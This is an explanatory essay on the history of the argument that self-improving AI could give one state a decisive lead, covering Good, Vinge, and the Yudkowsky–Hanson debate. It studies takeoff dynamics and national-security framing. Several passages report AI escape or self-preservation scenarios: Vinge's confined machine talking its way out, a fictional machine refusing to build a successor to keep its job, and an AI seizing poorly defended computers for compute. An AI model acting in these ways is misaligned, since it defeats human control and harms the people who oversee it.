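# How the idea of self-improving AI became a national security argument, from I. J. Good to the deterrence proposals of the 2020s

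## What the recursion argument says

The recursion argument is the claim that artificial intelligence able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, and so could give whoever starts first a lead that rivals cannot close. The British statistician I. J. Good put forward the first half, about machines improving themselves, in the 1960s. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers added to it over the following decades, and by 2024 some writers were using it to argue that the first country to automate AI research could dominate the rest. People have since drawn three policies from it: racing to be first, threatening to sabotage anyone who tries, and agreeing on limits.

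In full, the argument has five steps.

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do that research better or faster.
3. The gain outruns the growing difficulty of further progress.
4. The first project to start pulls away from the second.
5. Its lead converts into power over other states.

Steps 1 and 2 are about machines. Step 3 is about returns, or how much progress each extra unit of research effort produces. Steps 4 and 5 are about rivals, and they do not follow from the first three, because steps 1 to 3 could hold while every laboratory in the world sped up together and none pulled away. Different authors supplied the steps at different times, often to answer different questions.

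### The machines

Automated AI research is AI research and development carried out by AI systems. It is "full" when it needs no human researchers. Partial automation already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reported that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase.

Writing code is probably an easier part of the job than choosing what to try next. To test the harder skill, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and Favaro and Clark write of the fully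 autonomous version that "we are not there yet".

Step 2 is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or designs a better successor, which then does the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. A leading developer employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one such developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

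Loops like this have existed for a long time, since better chips run better software for designing chips. Proponents of the recursion argument say the difference would be how much of the loop runs without people. As AI systems take over more of the tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways a better AI system can help with AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is how much research the system gets out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it can already perform. Efficiency gains are like adding more automated researchers, which does not help with a task that none of them can do. If only efficiency improves, the loop eventually stalls on the tasks that still require humans, so capability must keep rising too.

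### The returns

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) gave the name "intelligence explosion" to recursive self-improvement that is fast enough to leave human ability far behind. Chan and colleagues instead define the term by pace, as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A burst that produced three years of progress in two months and then stopped would meet their definition but might well not meet Good's.

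In the recursion argument, this process leads to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers call it "hard" or "fast" if it takes days to months and "soft" or "slow" if it takes years or decades.

Whether there is an explosion depends on step 3. Good thought that one would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later treated it as a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. The gains could shrink each time, because easy discoveries come first. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken far more research labour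 over time. Researchers now state the condition as a number, r, which has to exceed 1 for a fully automated loop to accelerate.

Step 3 can also fail if parts of the research process don't speed up. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, those parts limit the pace of the whole. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can never run more than ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Anthropic has already seen a mild case, in which Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit, because researchers need it to run the experiments that show which ideas work.

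New chips and data centres take years to build, so recent versions of the argument concentrate on software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the case in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through better algorithms, training methods and data on existing hardware. This progress would not have to wait for new factories, but it would still need computing power to run experiments, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that point mixed. They write that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is not possible if the experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

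### Two projects, six months apart

Step 4 needs a worked example, because the word "lead" can mean two things in it.

Suppose two projects do the same work in the same order, one six months behind the other. The leader automates its research and from that day works at ten times its old pace. The follower reaches the same point six months later and speeds up by the same factor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the factor of ten to illustrate how fully autonomous AI research could fit a decade of AI development into a year. The table measures progress in months of work at the pre-automation pace, starting from the leader's level on the day it automates.

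| Months since the leader automated | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

By the time the follower automates, the capability gap has grown tenfold, from six months of ordinary progress to five years. It stays there for as long as both run at the same speed. The calendar gap is still six months, since the follower reaches each level half a year after the leader did.

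The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates this in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* with two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they are on the motorway.

The result rests on three assumptions.

This calculation assumes a constant speed-up. If each project instead keeps up the tenfold pace for only six months, then returns to normal because the easy discoveries have run out, the gap still reaches five years at month six. By month twelve, the follower has had its own fast six months, and the gap is back to six months. The leader therefore has a limited time to use its advantage. By contrast, if the speed-up keeps rising, the gap keeps widening.

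The argument also assumes that nobody steals or copies anything. A follower that obtained the leader's system at month three would make up thirty-three months of ordinary progress at once. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes theft as one way China could get back into the race. He argues that a state that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher (the numbers that make up the trained model) could launch its own intelligence explosion.

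Finally, the example assumes that neither side is short of computing power. A follower with more chips could overtake the leader. The leader also has to fit five years of progress into six months of machine time. According to Chan and colleagues, a single frontier training run can take three months or more, which leaves time for at most two consecutive runs. Developers could instead keep improving one model after its main training, though it is unclear how much progress that would allow.

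Rivals can copy discoveries without stealing them, and this kind of copying most weakened an early version of step 4. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a gradual takeoff, spread over many projects, might let one of them win outright. He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" and hoarding their discoveries. Leaks, spying and sales might cut a one-year lead to six months, but by then six months would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. (That range looks high, because he assumes elsewhere in the post that progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, which makes six months worth 5 to 50 years.) He did not expect spying to speed up along with research, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

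In the later review, Kokotajlo withdrew the main argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If most of the leader's new ideas come from public research, then the follower shares most of the leader's acceleration. In the limiting case, both projects speed up tenfold on the same day. The leader is still ahead by six months of ordinary work, but the follower now covers that distance in about eighteen days. The six-month example therefore assumes that only the leader speeds up, and step 4 weakens as more of the progress is shared. Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

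### From a lead to power over states

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in Kokotajlo's title, "decisive strategic advantage", in 2014. It means a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, though the holder might be too cautious or too scrupulous to use it.

Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how large a technological lead a state would need to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. He claims that several times in the past three centuries, one state could have conquered the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. By this reasoning, a thirty-year lead was enough, and if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would give the same advantage. He adds that he is not a historian. The claim is also hard to test, since no state ever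 held a thirty-year lead over all the others at once.

By that standard, the leader in the table, five years ahead in AI, falls well short. Step 5 therefore requires a further assumption, that a lead in AI turns into a larger lead in weapons. Aschenbrenner makes this assumption because he expects superintelligent systems to make decades of progress in military research quickly. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he writes, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Chan and colleagues are more guarded. They write that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. But even superhuman systems may not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments and supply chains for specialised materials take time. Rivals may also gain the same capabilities soon afterwards.

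There is a further gap between steps 4 and 5, because the project in step 4 is at present usually a company, while the power in step 5 belongs to a state. For the state to gain that power from the company's work, its government has to take over the project, buy its product, or at least keep the product from rivals. Kokotajlo has also imagined the reverse, in which a corporation gains control of its government.

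### The cases by date

The main texts and debates changed different steps of the argument:

- 1962 to 1993, I. J. Good and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge: steps 1 and 2, with Good asserting step 3.
- 2008, Yudkowsky against the economist Robin Hanson: steps 3 and 4, on whether one project could outrun the rest of the world.
- By 2014, arms-race models and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: steps 4 and 5, on what a lead is worth and what rivals risk to get one.
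- The 2020s, the move from a machine that edits itself to a workforce of automated researchers: step 1 in a new form, and step 3 as something to estimate from data.
- 2024, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*: step 5, with the United States and China as the rivals and months as the unit.
- 2016 to 2024, documents of the US government: step 5, up to a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AI.
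- 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*: step 4, because rivals who see the lead coming may sabotage it.
- 2026, proposals for limits between states: step 4 again, with agreements meant to keep anyone from starting alone.

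## I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, 1962 to 1993

Others before Good had thought that machines might overtake people. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, remarked in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip us. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Ulam's recollection but thinks von Neumann still meant ordinary progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. Neither Turing's remark nor von Neumann's, as Ulam recalled it, was about machines designing better machines.

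Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is usually dated to 1965, but he had it earlier. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, his 1959 IBM research report, already describes using a good enough machine to design a better one, leading to an "explosion". He wrote that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In his papers of the 1960s, he cited this report alongside a book review he had published in 1951, so he may have had the idea as early as Turing's remark.

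### A machine taught its own construction

Good's 1962 chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described how people might develop such a machine. It appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited, and some of the chapter is plainly written for fun.

Computers of the time could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. Good thought that programming alone might not take them much further, and that engineers might have to build networks resembling the brain. People would train these networks much as they train a baby, by demonstration and reward. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors were human for only about the last million, so Good concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a baby would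 multiply the cost many times, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

At this stage, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". He expected medicine to advance rapidly from one month to the next, and thought human scientists might have a lesser role. In a note, he defined "explosive" as much faster than any science had developed before. This is a weaker claim than his later paper's prediction of an intelligence explosion, because one generation of very good machines could speed up medicine without producing a second.

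Good's point about evolution is the closest he came to an argument about returns, but it is not a strong one. It relies on how long natural selection took, which may be a poor guide to what engineers find hard. His own examples suggest this, since computers could already play draughts, which he said lizards cannot do because their brains are too small. The evolutionary record also ends with human beings, so while it might show that producing a Newton takes little more than producing an ordinary person, it cannot show how hard it would be to go beyond Newton.

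Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he allowed that one might stop the process. People would then have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and could also translate and write some uninspired poetry. The main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women, who might break through the ceiling for machines.

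In one of his notes, Good described how a ceiling could arise if a brain with more than a certain number of neurons ran into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer. For example, our heads may be about as big as they can be without making us top-heavy, and our neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise. These are limits on bodies, so they are a fair reason to think that a machine could exceed us. But the problem of organisation, if it exists, would apply to any large enough network, including an artificial one.

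An editor added a further objection in brackets after the chapter. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection is reasonable. It differs from the idea of a ceiling on machine intelligence, because the machines could keep getting cleverer while the problems got harder at the same rate.

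Good thought there should sooner or later be only one of these machines, "under the control of the United Nations", because several might come into conflict. If the first two were built in America and Russia, he thought they need not fight. They could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide" to connect themselves into a single machine. He gave the idea a slogan, "Oracles of the world unite!", and called it a possible route to world government.

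The passage ends with a joke and should be read with caution, but it shows that Good had imagined two superpowers each building such a machine in 1962, and that his answer was common control. He did not suggest that either country should try to be first. In his scenario neither country has a significant lead, and the danger is a fight between the two machines, whereas later writers feared that one country would dominate the rest.

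His reason for expecting a merger is thin. He had argued a few lines earlier that it would be economical for machines to communicate and act as one, since, unlike human committees, they would not have to use speech. That explains why two machines with the same aims would gain from a link, but not why machines built for opposing governments would have the same aims, or why Washington and Moscow would let them connect. He guessed that "all this" would happen in 1978.

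### "Unquestionably"

Good's second paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began as talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963, amended it in May 1964 and published it in 1965. Most of the paper is about the brain, particularly how overlapping groups of neurons might store memories and meanings. The widely quoted passage is a few sentences long and comes near the start.

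Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, such a machine could design even better machines. There would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Part of Good's conclusion is true by definition. A machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at everything has left human intelligence behind before it designs anything. Good's premises do not establish the further claim of an intelligence explosion, that the gap would then keep growing, and quickly.

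If the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, it might design a successor that scores 150. If each later gain is half the size of the one before, the next machines score 175 and 187.5, and none ever reaches 200. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but there is no intelligence explosion. If each machine instead scores 50 percent higher than the one before, the scores run 100, 150, 225 and keep rising without limit. The speed of that rise depends on how long each redesign takes. If each takes twice as long as the last, the scores still rise without limit, but more and more slowly.

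Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow holds only if the gains from each redesign don't shrink and the redesigns don't take too long. He gave no reason to think this was more likely than the alternatives, and later researchers had to put the question in a form they could model.

Good discussed cost in reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that this overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. The 1962 chapter had put the extra cost of going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton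 at a small percentage. Good showed no working for either figure. Both figures also concern what people get by spending more money on a machine, and neither estimates how much a machine could improve the next design by applying its own intelligence.

Building a machine, unlike designing one, also takes parts and money. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, and he did not expect funders to provide anything like that much. A successor would need funding too, unless its designer found a much cheaper method. Good touched on the problem when he discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He suggested that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The 1965 paper therefore includes both forms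 of recursive self-improvement, the machine that designs a successor and the machine that upgrades itself, and both require somebody to supply the equipment.

The paper's best-known sentence is that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". People often quote it without the condition Good attached, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that this means Good did not expect people to know how to control it. The condition is a large one, because a machine that people did not yet control would have to tell them how to control it, and they would have to be able to tell whether its advice was honest. Good did not discuss how either would happen.

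Quotations also tend to omit the paper's opening claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good did not say there what threatened human survival. He later says that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat infers that Good had nuclear arms, pollution and war in mind, which is plausible for a paper of the early 1960s. The opening claim is in some tension with another possibility Good mentions, that the human race will become redundant.

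The word "early" in that sentence conveys urgency, as do later arguments for racing, but Good's reason for hurrying concerned mankind as a whole. The 1965 paper does not mention rival states, which had a paragraph or two in the 1962 chapter, nor does it mention Russia, a summit or the United Nations. It cites the 1962 chapter only as one of three references beside the words "intelligence explosion".

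Good's attempt to price the machine shows how far he was from thinking about national advantage. An economist had estimated the value of John Maynard Keynes, "to the world", at no less than £100,000 million. Good used that sum as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million units, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of one unit (£100 million), and thought even this might be hard to raise before the machine existed. He did not consider that a government afraid of a rival's machine might well pay more.

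Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but his guesses about its design have been more accurate. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network, trained by positive and negative reinforcement, and very good at using ordinary language.

### A codebreaker and a typist

Good knew more than most academics about what computers could do for a state at war. He joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in 1941 and worked under Turing on German naval ciphers. He later worked on the project that produced the codebreaking machine Colossus. After a few years at the University of Manchester, he returned to government codebreaking at GCHQ, where he worked from 1948 to 1959.

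Barrat partly connects Bletchley Park to the intelligence explosion. He reasons that because a computing machine had helped to save the world in the 1940s, Good may have hoped that a cleverer one would do it again. But Barrat also writes that the one did not lead directly to the other. Good gave a different origin, telling an interviewer in 1996 that he wrote the essay after looking into artificial neural networks. Barrat dates this interest to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron, an early neural network. That is probably too late, since Good's IBM report on perceptrons, which already included the idea of an intelligence explosion, dates from 1959.

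The 1965 paper contains one other possible trace of defence work, Good's thanks to "Mrs. Euthie Anthony of IDA" for typing it. The initials fit the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American organisation that does research for the Department of Defense, but Good does not spell them out or mention any work of his own there. Even if he meant that institute, the acknowledgement shows only who typed the paper. Nothing in the text suggests that a defence institute asked for the argument or had any use for it.

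### "Someone else will get them first"

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI programs, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain.

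Vinge quoted Good's passage, including the condition about docility, and thought that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. One was the loss of human control. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge offered little more support than Good had for the claim that each gain in intelligence would lead to another. He wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would make progress much faster, and that "there seems no reason" why this progress should not include still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale, which leaves doubters to supply a reason. He supported the claim with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems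 thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, he argued, would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. If the analogy holds, it is evidence for one more big jump in speed, but not for a series of jumps that each arrive sooner than the last.

Vinge described a future in which the Singularity never happens. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain. Hardware improvement might then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have very powerful computers but no runaway self-improvement. This is a good account of how step 1 of the recursion argument, in which machines become able to do the research that improves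 machines, could fail. Vinge did not describe a future in which superhuman machines work on their successors and the work gets harder.

Vinge's main addition was the argument that competition would bring about the Singularity if it was possible, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He wrote that advances in automation bring such compelling economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Good had imagined two countries with a machine each, and Vinge's argument explained why neither would hold back. There is no sign that Vinge took the idea from Good, whose 1962 chapter is not in his list of sources.

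The premise is most convincing against a ban in one country. If the United States alone forbade a line of research, others could continue it, and an American government would hesitate to impose the ban if it knew this. The premise is less convincing against a ban that all the major powers accept and can check, because it is unclear who the "someone else" would be. Vinge's opening claim covers such a ban, since he speaks of all the governments of the world, but his reason for it does not. He gives no historical examples of bans that failed or held, and the only ban he mentions is fictional, from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

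Vinge could have made a better case from his own phrase "every advance in automation". Governments might agree never to build a superhuman machine and still want each small improvement that leads up to one, because each is worth having on its own and none looks like the dangerous one. That would make a ban hard to draft as well as hard to enforce.

Vinge returned to competition when he discussed safety. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and examining what they produced before using it. Vinge thought physical confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that an hour for the masters is more than a century for the prisoner. Given enough years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

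Vinge thought that rules built into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. In his account, competition would first defeat the ban and then the safeguards. His claim about safeguards depends on safe machines being clearly worse at what people want from them, which he asserted without argument.

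Vinge suggested that people could still influence the "initial conditions", perhaps by working on ways to amplify human intelligence. He did not advise anyone to race. But anyone who accepts his premise that a ban only hands the technology to somebody else, and who distrusts that somebody, has a reason to build it first.

### Who gets the power

In 1998 Good expressed a similar but gloomier view of competition. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year and asked for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, who published the relevant lines after Good's death. In them Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, about the survival of man, and says he now suspects that "survival" should read "extinction". He expects the machines to take over because "international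 competition" leaves people unable to stop them, and he compares us to lemmings.

Good's 1998 remarks are a few sentences in a private document, and he did not argue for them. He had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes in 1959, but his view of the role of states had changed. In 1959 he thought the outcome depended on how the machines handled the problem, and in 1962 he wrote that the American and Russian machines could be expected to settle matters between themselves. By 1998 he thought competition between countries would stop people from keeping control.

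Neither Good nor Vinge ever explained how a lead would give a country power. Vinge comes closest when he lists military advantage among the reasons nobody will stop, but he means the advantage gained from each ordinary advance along the way. He did not say how large a lead anyone would need, how long it would last, or what a government would do with it. His argument about confinement implies that the builders of a superhuman machine would not be giving it orders for long. One of his reviewers worried that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". This is the closest his paper comes to describing a human winner, and it does not link that elite to any country.

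No country gains an advantage in Good's work either. In 1962 he has the Americans and Russians end up sharing one machine, and in the 1998 note the machines take over from everyone. Neither man's work includes step 5 of the recursion argument, in which the leader's country gains power over the others. Their gloomier passages give a reason to doubt that step, because a country that builds the machine first but cannot control it does not gain the machine's power.

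## The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate on a sudden takeoff

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether the first project to build a self-improving machine would leave all the others behind. Good and Vinge had not asked this question. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts along with guest contributions, later essays and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

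Yudkowsky thought takeoff would probably be local. One project, perhaps a small team or a single machine, would improve itself until it was more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson expected a global takeoff, in which growth speeds up across many firms that trade with and copy one another. Both expected enormous change. Hanson thought the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, might come to double every month or so. They therefore disagreed mostly about step 4 of the recursion argument, whether the leader pulls away, though they kept coming back to step 3, the returns to research.

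### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky argued from the history of how brains and knowledge had improved. Over millions of years, natural selection built better brains. Human brains then stayed roughly the same while people accumulated knowledge, including methods for getting more of it, such as science. Knowledge led to better tools and more food, which supported more people who could add to it. But nobody could use any of this to redesign the brain. An AI that rewrote its own code could make itself more intelligent, then use that intelligence to improve itself further.

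Yudkowsky illustrated the difference self-improvement could make with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who buys more bonds with it earns interest on the interest. The first owner's total is y = mt, a straight line, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. With reinvestment, the equation becomes dy/dt = my. The total then grows faster the larger it gets, following the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI. He used them to explain why trends from before AI could improve itself might not continue afterward.

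Some systems can improve themselves, but only once or a few times. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code and speed itself up, perhaps by 50%. But the faster version applies the same optimisations as the original, so a second pass achieves nothing. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement and then stopped making progress.

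Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement should either stop early or take off. For progress to stay at a pace people could follow, the returns would have to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. He called this narrow range the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), readers objected to his claim that self-improvement would either stall or explode. One noted that the growth rate m in dy/dt = my can take any value, so growth can happen at any speed. This is correct, since money that compounds at 2% a year neither stops growing nor explodes. Yudkowsky's argument requires a stronger kind of feedback, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

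Another reader asked Yudkowsky how he could call a soft takeoff unlikely when he had also written that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard one. He replied that these were different problems. Astronomers can estimate how small a region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where it will go. Takeoff speeds that suit people, he thought, were likewise a tiny part of the possible range. His answer works only if nothing ties the speed to human life, but as one commenter pointed out, people do the early work of improving an AI, perhaps for many years, and it relies on them for parts even after that. A human pace is therefore likelier, at least at the start, than its small share of the possible speeds suggests.

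Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps from other causes. An AI that was improving slowly might gain thousands of times more computing power by renting it, or by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. It might also come to understand AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, and he expected the fastest improvement to start then.

### A factor of 1.0006

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction to show how small a difference might separate a fizzle from an explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the figures for the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

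When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. Fermi's team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from their reactor in steps. After each step, the neutron count rose and levelled off, until they pulled the rod out another twelve inches and the count kept climbing. With k now at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before they shut the reactor down.

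The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, by atoms that take a while to break down. Without those neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had reached 1.0006 with only the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

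The value of k therefore determines whether the reaction grows, and the length of each round determines how fast. For an AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. A round takes years if it requires a new chip factory but might take hours if it only requires new code. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour. With its gains reinvested, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. This is why he expected a self-improving AI to work on its software before it waited for better chips.

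Yudkowsky said he was not arguing that AI must behave like uranium. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would take the pile past the threshold, and nobody can do this for AI. Another difference counts against Yudkowsky's argument. In the reactor, k stayed much the same from one round to the next unless somebody moved the rod, whereas in AI research it could start above 1 and then fall below it as the easy discoveries run out.

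### Many small insights

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make further ones. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools had apparently not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

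Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Scott Alexander's retelling of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the people who designed them. That seems fair. The example shows that a team can have the right idea decades early and achieve little with it, but Engelbart's team still thought with ordinary brains.

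Hanson based his forecast on about four past jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each led to much faster growth. He thought another jump would take a few years at most. Some jumps had an outright winner. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, and humans displaced chimps. Farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily. He therefore expected the next jump to be worldwide too, unless AI projects turned out to be nearly as bad at sharing information with each other as humans and chimps were. These few cases point both ways, so his conclusion depends heavily on how much information AI projects can share.

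Hanson was also unimpressed by Yudkowsky's claim that most models of self-improvement either stop or explode. He compared it to a start-up arguing that demand for its product will grow either more slowly than the interest rate or much faster, and that even a 0.1% chance of the fast case justifies the investment. Investors are right to be sceptical, he thought, because very few companies grow like that. Hanson also thought feedback was common. Better transport, for example, creates larger markets, which allow more specialised firms, which improve transport. Yudkowsky replied that companies such as Microsoft and Google had grown explosively, and that no economic feedback had ever changed the design of the brain.

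Their dispute reflected a disagreement about method. Hanson thought it was too easy to invent theories about the distant future, and wanted to use only ideas that had already worked on familiar problems. Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested before humans existed, would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

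### What rivals could copy

Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap grows when a design depends on a few crucial choices, and when past wins help a firm win again. It shrinks when firms need each other's products, share standards or learn what their rivals are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. Hanson was not sure he understood this, and did not see why AIs would build on past wins more than human teams with tools do.

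They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he thought a system's knowledge matters more than its architecture. Many projects can also build up knowledge together and trade it. Yudkowsky did not think Cyc was dangerous, and said that giving it a Moon-sized computer would not change his mind.

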